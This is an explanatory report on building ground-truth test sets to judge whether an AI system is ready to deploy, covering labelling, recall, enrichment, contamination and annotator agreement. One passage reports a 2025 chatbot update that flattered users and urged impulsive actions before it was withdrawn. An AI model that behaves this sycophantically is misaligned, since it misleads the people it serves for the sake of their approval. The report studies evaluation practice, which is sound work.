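# Ground-truth test sets for deciding whether an AI system is ready to deploy

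## What a ground-truth test set is and what cannot be known without one

A ground-truth test set is a collection of cases for which people have settled the right answer or action without using the output of the AI system they want to test. They run the system on those cases and count how often its output matches the settled answers. Software developers call this an evaluation, or "eval". Medical researchers similarly compare a new diagnostic test with a definitive one, the gold standard, before clinicians rely on it. The aim is to learn how the system performs before its owner deploys it to handle real people's requests.

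Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) built a typical ground-truth test set in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*. They wanted a language model to draft answers to students' questions, and complained that many such tools go into classrooms without rigorous testing. They drew 200 questions at random from the 1,140 that students had asked in one semester, then dropped 30 that contained personal data or made too little sense. An expert wrote an answer to each of the remaining 170. Each question, together with the student's code and the tests it failed, is called a case. The answer accepted as right is the ground truth, and the expert's written record of it is the label. The grader compares the system's output with the label. It can be a person or a simple program, but here it was a second language model, which scored each draft from 0 to 5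 by how well it covered the expert's teaching points. The researchers also scored the answers that teachers had given during the course, which averaged 2.9, compared with 3.3 for the model Gemini 3 Flash.

For an agent, an AI system that acts through software tools, the label may describe a state of affairs instead of a text. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked. An evaluator would check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

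Test labels can be wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) recomputed the labels of a public clinical benchmark and judged at least 27% of its 1,047 test labels to be likely mistakes. Labels also need to be independent of the system being tested, because a system that labels its own test set can score 100% however often it is wrong. In a less extreme case, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) used one language model to produce both the training examples and the test items, including their labels. The paper therefore describes its accuracy figures as agreement with that model. A model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the 1,065 test labels.

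### Training data, tuning data and public benchmarks

Developers fit a model's parameters to training data and use tuning data to choose among versions, settings and instructions. They should use test data only to measure the finished system. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinctions, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, but calls tuning data "validation data". It reserves the term "testing data" for data used in an independent evaluation to confirm expected performance before a system goes on the market.

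Training data should be kept out of the test because a model may remember the answers. Tuning on the test cases can also inflate scores, though less obviously. A team that tries fifty wordings of an instruction and keeps the best scorer has partly selected for wording that happens to suit those cases. Van Mullem and colleagues refined their instructions on the same course questions they later used to compare models, so their scores are probably a little too high. A fresh batch of questions from the following year would be a cleaner test.

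Public benchmarks are test sets that anyone can obtain and use to compare models quickly. In *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) warn that these benchmarks often do not fit the specific use and may have leaked into training data. Keeping test data secret helps prevent leaks, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has begun testing models on data that it withholds from their developers. But secret test data may still not fit the specific use. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the agency cautioned that results on its small early collection of tasks should not be taken to predict performance in all real uses. A clinic that wants to know how a system handles its own patients' messages needs a test set of such messages. NIST has also drafted a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their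 own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### Four measurements and one table

Four measurements are most relevant to whether to deploy. Accuracy is the share of cases that the system gets right. Refusal testing checks whether the system declines the requests it should decline and fulfils the rest. Red-flag recall is the share of rare, dangerous cases that the system catches, such as the one message describing a stroke among hundreds about prescriptions. Fairness testing compares error rates between groups of people, such as patients who write in their first language and those who do not.

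Whenever a system sorts cases into two piles, the arithmetic starts from a table with four cells. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, supply a real one. They tested an algorithm that searches health records for signs that breast cancer has returned, and four of them read the charts by hand to establish the truth. For 2,503 patients the charts settled whether the cancer had come back within three years of diagnosis. It had in 108. The published rates imply these counts:

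| | Cancer had returned | Cancer had not returned |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm flagged the patient | 68 true positives | 68 false positives |
| Algorithm did not flag the patient | 40 false negatives | 2,327 true negatives |

Four rates follow:

- Accuracy is all correct results over all cases: (68 + 2,327) / 2,503, or 95.7%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 68 / 136, or 50%.
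- Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of true positives that the system catches: 68 / 108, or 63%.
- Specificity is the share of true negatives that it leaves unflagged: 2,327 / 2,395, or 97.2%.

When the cases that matter are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the easy negatives. For example, a rule that never flagged anybody would have matched an accuracy of 95.7% in identifying cancer recurrence. It would have been right about all 2,395 patients whose cancer had not returned, but it would have missed every recurrence.

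### Why outputs alone give no error rate

Precision depends only on the top row of the table, but calculating recall requires the lower left cell. Nobody flagged the cases in that cell, and in ordinary operation nobody has a reason to look at them.

Suppose a clinic has an AI agent read 1,000 messages from patients and flag the urgent ones. The agent flags 60. Staff read those 60 and confirm that 45 are urgent, so precision is 45/60, or 75%. The other 940 messages have no labels. If m of them are urgent, recall is 45 / (45 + m), but the clinic can't determine m from the agent's output.

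| Urgent messages among the 940 | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 75% | 90% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| 45 | 75% | 50% | 98.4% | 94.0% |
| 940 | 75% | 4.6% | 0% | 4.5% |

The middle rows are more troubling than the bottom row, where every unflagged message is urgent and recall is an implausible 45/985. A manager who thinks about 5% of messages are usually urgent will expect 50 in the batch, which would mean the agent missed 5 and its recall is 90%. If the true share is 9%, the agent missed 45 and its recall is 50%. The agent flags the same 60 messages in both cases, so the clinic needs information from outside the system to choose between the two figures, such as labels for a random sample of the 940 unflagged messages. Even the 75% precision figure required staff to label 60 messages, and they knew when they read each one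 that the agent had flagged it.

The same gap appears in medical research when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who tested positive on a cheaper one. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) gives the example of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 went on to angiography, the invasive procedure that settles whether a patient has coronary artery disease. They included 427 of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan and 44 of the 1,265 with a negative one. Among those 471, the scan had caught 195 of the 200 who had the disease, an apparent recall of 97.5%. But 5 of the 44 checked negatives had the disease. If the same proportion held for all 1,265, the scan missed about 144 people and its recall was about 82%. Another method, which allows for the possibility that the disease itself influenced who went on to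 angiography, gives 71%. Deciding between these figures would require more angiographies.

### What people rely on instead

Organisations without a test set usually have something else that feels like evidence. The most persuasive is a good demonstration, but its success depends heavily on who chose the cases. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models from six leading laboratories 41 questions about a folder of financial documents. The models answered 92% to 100% of questions correctly when they required two linked look-ups, even with irrelevant documents in the folder, but only 38% to 71% when they required five. Only seven questions required five look-ups, so the individual percentages are rough, but all six models dropped sharply. A demonstration that used only two-look-up questions would have made any of these models look nearly faultless.

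Users can like an update that makes a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but a few expert testers felt that something was slightly off. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please at the expense of truth or good sense, and OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release. User approval was a poor measure of this fault because the fault was a tendency to please users. Users are better at judging factual matters, but not well enough to replace a label. In *But it sounded confident*,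 a study of medical advice from a chatbot, participants often recognised inaccurate advice as incorrect, but not always.

A system's stated confidence carries information about its accuracy, but the relationship between the two differs from model to model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strong positive relationship overall, along with overconfidence on some tasks and confidence that varies too little with the difficulty of the question. On a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez ran, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol got 97% of the answers right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84%.

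ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 four-choice questions to 15 models and scored them by the average squared gap between stated probability and result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Someone who guesses blindly and honestly states 25% each time can expect 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Many of the questions were designed to catch overconfidence, so the result does not transfer directly to a clinic's inbox. But the only way to find out what "90% sure" is worth in that inbox is to compare the system's statements with labels, which is the work that the confidence figure was supposed to save.

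An absence of complaints does not show that a system works, because a complaint requires somebody to notice an error and connect it with the system. A patient whose urgent message went unflagged may get better, or may go to an emergency department and never learn that an agent had read the message. Anthropic describes teams without evals as "flying blind", waiting for complaints, fixing what they can reproduce, and hoping that nothing else has broken. The complaints that do arrive do not give an error rate either, because user feedback leans towards bad experiences, as Rudd and colleagues note, and omits the errors that nobody noticed.

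### A bad score and no score

Knowing that its recurrence algorithm has a recall of 63% is useful to a hospital, even if the figure is disappointing. The algorithm will miss about 37 in every 100 recurrences, so the hospital can use it to find likely cases for review but not to rule recurrence out, or lower the threshold for a flag and measure how much precision falls. It can also check whether next year's version is better. The clinic with the 1,000 messages has no such basis for a decision about its agent. The agent may well be excellent, perhaps far better than the hospital's algorithm, but a missing score is not evidence of either good or poor performance.

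A developer can also have tests for some behaviours but not others. OpenAI had evaluations of mathematics, coding and much else for its April 2025 update, but none for the behaviour that forced it to withdraw the update. It is therefore better to ask whether anyone has measured each behaviour that matters than whether the system as a whole has been tested.

Few people would dispute that a system known to miss an unacceptable share of emergencies is unready to deploy. The claim that a system is also unready when nobody knows how many it misses is more contentious. This claim is about what the system's owner can know, so it would apply even to a system that later turned out to be very good. How far it holds depends on how much harm a hidden error can do and what people would use instead, which are questions for the decision to deploy.

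## Choosing the test cases

The clinic whose agent flagged 60 of 1,000 messages could start labelling now, but the agent's scores would depend heavily on which messages staff chose. Staff choosing from memory will mostly pick odd or alarming messages. If they take the latest hundred instead, they may get mostly questions about flu jabs from a single week.

Rudd and colleagues list five properties that a test set should have, which they call the "5 D's":

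- Defined scope: the cases match the tasks that the system is meant to perform.
- Demonstrative of production usage: the cases resemble what real users send.
- Diverse: the cases cover the variety of the problem.
- Decontaminated: none of the cases appeared in the system's training data.
- Dynamic: the owner keeps adding new cases and removing outdated ones.

The second and third properties conflict. A faithful sample of the clinic's inbox consists mostly of prescription requests, so it isn't very diverse, while a set with equal numbers of each kind of message doesn't resemble the inbox. A team can have both properties if it collects a faithful sample and a diverse set separately and records which set each case belongs to.

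### Writing down the expected behaviour

The work starts with a list of the requests that the system may handle and what it should do with each type. For the clinic, the list might begin like this:

| Type of message | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| Repeat prescription | Leave unflagged and send to the pharmacy team |
| Symptoms that may need care the same day | Flag as urgent |
| Request for a diagnosis | Decline and offer an appointment |
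| Symptoms too vague to judge | Pass to a nurse |

Writing the list of test cases tends to reveal disagreements. A nurse may consider a child's fever urgent, while the engineer who wrote the agent's instructions considers it routine. Anthropic warns that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about edge cases. It also advises teams to start early, because a team that waits has to infer what counts as success from a system that is already running.

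For each behaviour it covers, a test set needs some cases where the behaviour is right and some where it is wrong. When Anthropic tested whether its Claude chatbot searched the web at the right times, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. If every question had needed a search, a model that always searched would have scored perfectly.

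### Sampling real requests

A random sample of real requests should form the core of the set, because the system's scores on it directly estimate how the system will perform on ordinary traffic. Every request in the chosen period should have the same chance of being selected, and the period should be long enough to include weekends, holidays and busy seasons.

It also matters whether the sample is drawn from all the questions received or only from those that were answered. Of the 170 student questions that Van Mullem and colleagues kept, teachers had answered only 134. The students had solved the others themselves or no longer needed help. Sampling from the teachers' replies would have left out those 36 questions, about a fifth of the total, even though an automatic system would have had to answer them.

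Their exclusions are more debatable. The 30 questions they dropped included some that lacked context, were unrelated to the course or asked about grades. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of answer quality, but students will send such questions to a live system too, and the remaining 170 don't show how it would respond to them. A team that plans to deploy should keep these questions and write down how the system should respond, such as by asking for the missing code.

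Rudd and colleagues suggest comparing test scores with surveys of user satisfaction. If scores are high but users are unhappy, the test cases probably do not represent what users send to the system.

### Adding rare cases and correcting for them

If 2% of the clinic's messages are urgent, a random sample of 200 will contain about four, far too few to measure recall. The usual remedy is enrichment, which means adding more cases of the rare type until there are enough. The clinic could find them by looking up patients who went to an emergency department and reading what they had written in the days before. It should not search the agent's own flags, because those include only the emergencies that the agent already catches.

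Enrichment makes recall measurable but distorts precision, because precision depends on prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive. Suppose the agent has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and compare 1,000 messages from an enriched set with 1,000 from the inbox:

| | Enriched set, 50% urgent | Inbox, 2% urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 500 | 20 |
| Urgent messages flagged | 400 | 16 |
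| Other messages | 500 | 980 |
| Other messages flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Precision | 400/450 = 89% | 16/114 = 14% |

The agent is the same in both columns, but 49 of every 50 messages in the inbox are not urgent, so a false-alarm rate of 10% produces far more false alarms than there are emergencies. A manager who had read the 89% figure would expect about nine in ten flags to be real, when in fact six out of seven would be false alarms.

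With p for the prevalence in real traffic, the correction is:

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The estimate of p, the share of messages that are urgent, comes from the random sample, which is one reason to keep that sample separate from the added cases. With the same recall and specificity, precision is 7% if p is 1% and 25% if p is 4%. Four urgent messages in a random sample of 200 would be compatible with either value of p.

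Weighting gives the same answer and works better when several types of message have been added. Each test case counts as the number of real messages it represents. In the example, each urgent message in the enriched set represents 20/500, or 0.04, of a message in the inbox, and each other message represents 980/500, or 1.96. Multiplying the 400 correct flags by 0.04 and the 50 false alarms by 1.96 gives 16 and 98, as before. Applying the same weights to accuracy raises it from 85% in the enriched set to 89.8% in the inbox.

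Both methods assume that the added cases are as hard as the real ones. If the clinic adds textbook emergencies with crushing chest pain, it will overestimate recall, because some real emergency patients write only that they have felt "a bit off" since last night. If it adds many harmless messages that mention an old heart attack, it will underestimate specificity. Weights can correct for how often a type of case appears, but not for how difficult the chosen examples are.

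### Past failures and invented cases

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures from the bug tracker, the support queue and developers' manual checks. That is enough early in development, when each change to a system tends to have a large effect, but too few to support a decision to deploy. Past failures are also unsuitable for estimating an error rate, because developers have usually worked on exactly those cases. They are better used to check that repaired faults have not returned.

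Invented cases cover situations that have not happened yet or that a sample is unlikely to contain. For example, a patient might ask for a repeat prescription and mention in the last line that they have taken the whole packet. The clinic should know what its agent would do with that message before anybody sends it.

### What AI-written cases lose

People are slow and expensive writers of test cases, so many teams now ask a language model to write them. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, a paper about a language model for military use, grade their test sets by how much experts contributed:

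| Grade | Who wrote the cases | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Experts, with no AI help | The experts themselves |
| Silver | AI helped at some stage | Experts checked every case |
| Bronze | The research team | No military expert |

Their gold set has 142 questions on cyber operations, all written by one former army specialist. Their largest silver set has 5,000 questions, which three army officers vetted. They use bronze sets only during development and do not report the scores. They accept that some bias may remain in silver sets even after experts have checked every case. Their own silver sets may be biased because the AI pipeline that wrote them also wrote the model's training data, with different instructions, so the model may have been familiar with the style of the questions.

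Rudd and colleagues use the words more loosely. They call synthetic sets silver and think a team can gradually improve one into a golden set. That is impossible under the EdgeRunner definitions, which depend on who wrote the cases, because checking a case doesn't change who wrote it.

A test case can pass every validity check and still be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA, which covers negation, and DROP, which covers quantities. Sixteen language researchers compared the versions and often preferred the AI's, which followed the guidelines more closely. Gill and colleagues then kept only the valid items and gave both versions to five models, most of which did better on the AI's version. GPT-4o scored 61.7 out of 100 on the human-written version of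 DROP and 84.8 on the AI's. On CondaQA, it ranked last of the five models on the human-written questions and first on the AI's. These models are old now, and newer ones may write harder questions, but checking validity alone would not show whether they do.

A similar problem affects tests of conversational agents, where a second model often plays the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in a customer-service test with 451 real people, keeping the agent and the 165 tasks the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A simulated customer tends to give a full name, email address and order number at once, while a person may write only that they need help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its turns were short, compared with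 29% of people's.

The choice of simulator also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one version of Claude Sonnet with another as the simulated user changed the same agent's measured success by nearly nine percentage points. Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for broad comparisons, provided that people then complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. It seems right to divide the work similarly for AI-written cases in general. They can help a team find faults cheaply, but the score used to decide on deployment should come from cases that people wrote.

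### Removing duplicates and personal data

Duplicates inside a test set give one kind of request more weight than the team intended. If forty patients have sent an identical refill request, the clinic can keep one copy and give it a weight of 40 if it wants the score to reflect how often the request occurs. The team also has to remove test cases that appear in the training or tuning data. FitzGerald and colleagues searched their training data for exact copies of test questions and answers, then for close matches, and removed the few they found. Patients often write several times about the same problem, so the clinic would also need to avoid splitting one patient's messages between the test set and the training or tuning data.

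Personal data is harder to remove without changing the sample. Van Mullem and colleagues could drop the questions that contained it because few did. Nearly every message to a clinic contains personal data, so staff there would have to replace names, addresses and dates of birth with invented ones, while keeping details that affect the right answer, such as the patient's age and medicines.

### Why public benchmarks do not replace local cases

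All this is expensive, while public benchmarks are often free and can be good enough for drawing up a shortlist. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ranked 39 models on public datasets alone and then with its own datasets added. The two rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.914 for summarising and 0.877 for answering questions, where 1 would mean an identical order. But 12 models moved at least five places in summarising, and 16 in answering questions.

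Both results are less clear than they look. The public datasets contributed to both rankings, which guarantees some agreement, and one of the internal sets had only 40 cases, so some of the movement is noise. But no ranking can show how often a model will misread a ministry's documents. The ministry's users and material differ from those in the public tests, and translating the tests does not help much. Dalerci and colleagues point out that a German version of a test of American civics is still not relevant to German civil servants.

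A second problem is contamination, where a model has already seen the test cases in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned a popular benchmark of 500 real bugs from public code. OpenAI had one model question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some of the tasks. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4%, such as tests that demanded details the task never mentioned. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes. The tests required that detail, but the task description did not explicitly require it.

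Popular benchmarks also saturate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score yet seen. By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed saturation. Older benchmarks showed it more often, and expert-curated ones less often. Keeping test data private made little difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the benchmarks were private. Saturation may mean that models have solved the task, but it leaves a buyer unable to use the benchmark to choose between the top models.

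### How reuse wears out a test set

A local set avoids contamination only while developers and their models have not seen it. The team should therefore split the set at random before tuning begins. It can consult one part daily during development, but should withhold the other until the final measurement.

Using scores on the locked cases to choose between versions of a system can inflate the reported score, even if nobody reads the cases. Suppose a team tests fifty versions of an agent on 100 locked cases, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. Each score will typically differ from 80% by about four points through chance. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the fifty will score about 89%, and the team will be tempted to report that figure. Versions of one system usually share most of their errors, so the real inflation would be smaller. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks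 with Richer Feedback?* (2026) makes the general point that once test scores influence the choice of model, standard guarantees about how far a score can be from its true value no longer apply directly, even if the test set is hidden.

Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than theory suggests. Thousands of papers reused ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, yet *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that models kept almost the same order on new photographs. Public scores on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, also predicted the order on private data well. Accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs did fall by 11% to 14%, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the fall to differences between the old and new photographs. One explanation for the limited damage is that a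 leaderboard has to get only the best score right, which is easier than scoring every entry accurately.

This is more reassuring for somebody choosing between models than for the clinic. The models stayed in the same order, but their accuracy was lower on new data, whatever the cause. The clinic needs to know whether its agent misses 5% or 15% of emergencies, and it will have far fewer cases than ImageNet. It should check the locked score rarely and record each time it does. Once a score has led to a change in the agent, the clinic should move those cases to the development set and find new ones for the next final test.

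### Golden samples and independent custody

In *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) propose that the developer should not hold the locked cases. They write about software that finds damaged buildings after earthquakes and storms. An emergency service may have to buy this software from a company whose claims it can't easily check. They define a "golden sample" as a set of cases that is used to estimate performance, is held only by an independent party, such as a regulator or a competition organiser, and is never published, even after the evaluation. "Golden" here refers to secrecy and custody, whereas the gold grade in the EdgeRunner paper refers to authorship.

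A test set held by an independent custodian still becomes less reliable with use, because entrants can tune their systems to the scores the custodian reports. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk that entrants had begun to overfit to them. A custodian therefore has to limit the number of attempts.

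Keeping test cases secret also has drawbacks. Somebody must pay experts to label cases that no other researcher can use, and outsiders cannot check the labels. The second drawback is serious, because a physician-supervised audit found many probable errors in one public clinical benchmark. Cioppa and colleagues also describe a compromise called the sealed exam. Developers submit their finished systems, an independent party tests them on unseen tasks, and everyone can inspect the tasks afterwards. Outsiders can then find bad labels, but each exam can be used only once.

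Cioppa and colleagues consider golden samples the most trustworthy option for public agencies buying a critical system. In most corporate purchasing of AI, they say, buyers rely instead on public leaderboards or the seller's own figures. A single clinic is unlikely to find a regulator willing to hold its messages, but it can act as its own custodian by withholding a few hundred labelled messages from the vendor and running the agent on them itself. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the test still sends the messages to the vendor, so the contract should forbid the vendor from keeping them or training on them.

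## Establishing the right answer for each case

A message in the clinic's sample becomes a test case only once someone has decided what the agent should have done with it. The clinic could ask a nurse, apply a written rule, find out what later happened to the patient, or look up what staff did with the message at the time. These methods can give different answers. A patient who writes about crushing chest pain may turn out to have heartburn, but most nurses would still want the agent to flag the message.

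### Where the answers come from

Expert judgement can cover almost any case, including those no rule anticipated, but it is expensive and inconsistent. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists reached 75% concordance on breast biopsies, but only 48% on borderline biopsies with abnormal cells. When pathologists read the same borderline slides twice, they agreed with their own first reading 53% of the time.

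A written rule gives the same answer whoever applies it, but a mistake in the rule affects every case it covers. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two test sets for AI systems that turn questions into database queries. The people who labelled one test set calculated patients' ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which adds a year to the age of anyone who hasn't yet had their birthday that year.

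Later outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion. They work well for checking predictions, such as whether a cancer will return, but less well for judging actions. If a patient sends an urgent message and the clinic calls them in quickly enough to prevent a stroke, the outcome looks the same as if the message had not been urgent.

Records of past decisions are the cheapest source of answers because they already exist, but they include the mistakes the organisation hopes to avoid. Van Mullem and colleagues therefore used teachers' replies to students only as a baseline for the models to beat. If they had used the replies as labels, a model could have lost marks for answering better than a busy teacher had.

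Whichever source a team chooses, the team should document how it labeled the cases. The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* include describing who chose the labels and how they produced them, and warning about labels at high risk of bias, such as cost of care used as a proxy for a patient's need.

### Selective labels

Outcomes are often missing, and which ones are missing depends on people's earlier decisions. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant. The available outcomes therefore come from people whom judges thought safe to release, perhaps for unrecorded reasons such as the defendant's behavior in court.

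*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. The company could check whether a borrower repaid a loan that its loan officers had approved and the AI would have refused, but it had no repayment record to check when the officers had refused a loan that the AI would have approved.

The missing outcomes can leave a wide range of possible default rates for the AI. Suppose the officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants and the AI would also approve 600, but only 500 applicants are on both lists. Of those 500, 25 default. Nobody knows whether the 100 applicants whom only the AI would approve would have repaid. The AI's default rate could therefore be anywhere from 4.2% (25/600), if they had all repaid, to 20.8% (125/600), if they had all defaulted. Collecting more records from the same officers would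 not narrow this range, because they would go on refusing the same kinds of applicants.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The method starts with the most lenient judge, who might release 90% of defendants. The model removes the riskiest of those released until only 80% of the judge's defendants remain. Researchers then compare how often these defendants fail to return with how often those released by a stricter judge, who releases 80%, fail to return. The comparison is fair only if both judges see similar defendants, and the method gives no information about people whom even the lenient judge would detain. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases everybody finds easy to screen out never enter the labelled data.

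More recent methods still have this limit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers by assuming that the recorded information explains which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case had some chance of being followed up. If the judge saw something that was not recorded, the paper offers only partial answers.

The clinic can establish the right answers more easily than the court or the lender, because a nurse can still read old messages that nobody passed on at the time. To find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, a lender would have to make loans to them.

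### A labelling protocol

Most of the clinic's labels will have to come from nurses applying written guidelines. The people who assign labels are called annotators, and a sound procedure for them has six steps:

1. Write guidelines that define each label, with examples that fall just on either side of the line.
2. Ask the annotators to label a small pilot batch, discuss their differences and revise the guidelines.
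3. Have at least two annotators label each case separately, without seeing each other's labels or the AI system's output.
4. Measure how far they agree beyond what chance would produce.
5. Send disputed cases to an adjudicator, who also works without seeing the system's output.
6. Record the original labels, the final label and the reason for it.

Teams need the pilot because they rarely foresee the questions that real cases raise. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet photographs that researchers use to test models. They had already studied the dataset's faults and expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but the annotators kept running into new questions, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. At first the annotators had to label every visible object, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The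 team then limited the labels to objects that stand out at first sight, and later began a second pass through the photographs it had already labelled. The clinic should likewise relabel any messages that its nurses labelled under an earlier version of the guidelines.

Annotators need to work without seeing the system's output because people tend to accept suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators. In the main part of the experiment, groups of five labelled 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccination, and the majority decided each label. The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels for the same quotes by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against annotators who had worked unaided and 0.79 against annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

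The suggestions did not save time either, but they made the annotators look more reliable. Five unaided annotators unanimously endorsed only 8% of GPT-4's labels, but the figure rose to 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance. The annotators were crowdworkers on a subjective task, and nurses might resist suggestions better, but the clinic can avoid the question by not showing nurses any suggestions.

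A model can still help after people have made their first judgement. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset about what a speaker's words reveal, annotators saw the model's labels only at that point, and an expert later reviewed the disagreements. The model had identified some examples that people missed. For instance, it had labelled "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. On a set of difficult photographs where GPT-4o disagreed with the ImageNet annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. That rate justifies rechecking labels when a model disagrees with them, but not letting the model decide.

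### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The percentage of cases on which two annotators agree can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two nurses separately label 200 messages:

| | Nurse B: urgent | Nurse B: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A: urgent | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Nurse A: not urgent | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

They agree on 182 messages, or 91%. But they would often agree even if they assigned labels at random, because both call most messages "not urgent". Nurse A calls 10% of messages urgent and nurse B 11%. At those rates, chance alone would make both choose "urgent" for 0.10 × 0.11, or 1.1%, of messages and "not urgent" for 0.90 × 0.89, or 80.1%. The expected agreement is therefore 81.2%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the nurses achieved:

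kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.91 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table also shows that the nurses agreed on only 12 of the 30 messages that at least one of them called urgent.

How high kappa needs to be depends on the purpose. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of psychiatric diagnoses in which the researchers rated a kappa of 0.60 to 0.79 as very good and anything below 0.20 as unacceptable. Diagnoses of major depression reached only 0.28, although the psychiatrists had structured criteria.

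Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If each nurse had called half of the 200 messages urgent and they had still disagreed on 18, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.82. The clinic should therefore not compare a kappa from its enriched set with one from its random sample.

Weighted kappa is a version of kappa for ordered scales that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Van Mullem and colleagues used it to compare an expert's scores with those of their grading model on a scale from 0 to 5. The scores matched exactly 55% of the time but were within one point 92% of the time, and weighted kappa was 0.655. Fleiss's kappa handles three or more annotators. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify grading criteria. The models agreed 80% of the time, but chance would have produced 65% agreement, so kappa was only 0.43.

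A high kappa does not prove that the labels are right. Two nurses who have learned the same wrong rule will agree perfectly.

### Settling disputed cases

If kappa is low, the clinic should read the disputed messages before it blames the nurses. Often the guidelines are vague, and clearer wording will settle a group of cases. Where the guidelines are clear, a senior clinician can decide the right answer.

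A common alternative is to ask more people and take a majority vote. This reduces random mistakes, but Volkov and colleagues note that it does not fix a bias the annotators share. They also cite evidence that one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowdworkers' labels when the categories are finely divided.

Testing the answer can settle some disputes without a vote. The expert in Van Mullem and colleagues' study applied each suggested fix to the student's code before accepting it as ground truth. In Jin and Zhu's audit, two reviewers separately examined each example that an AI checker had flagged, running queries on the database to test the checker's reasons. If they disagreed, the whole team of four discussed the example until they agreed.

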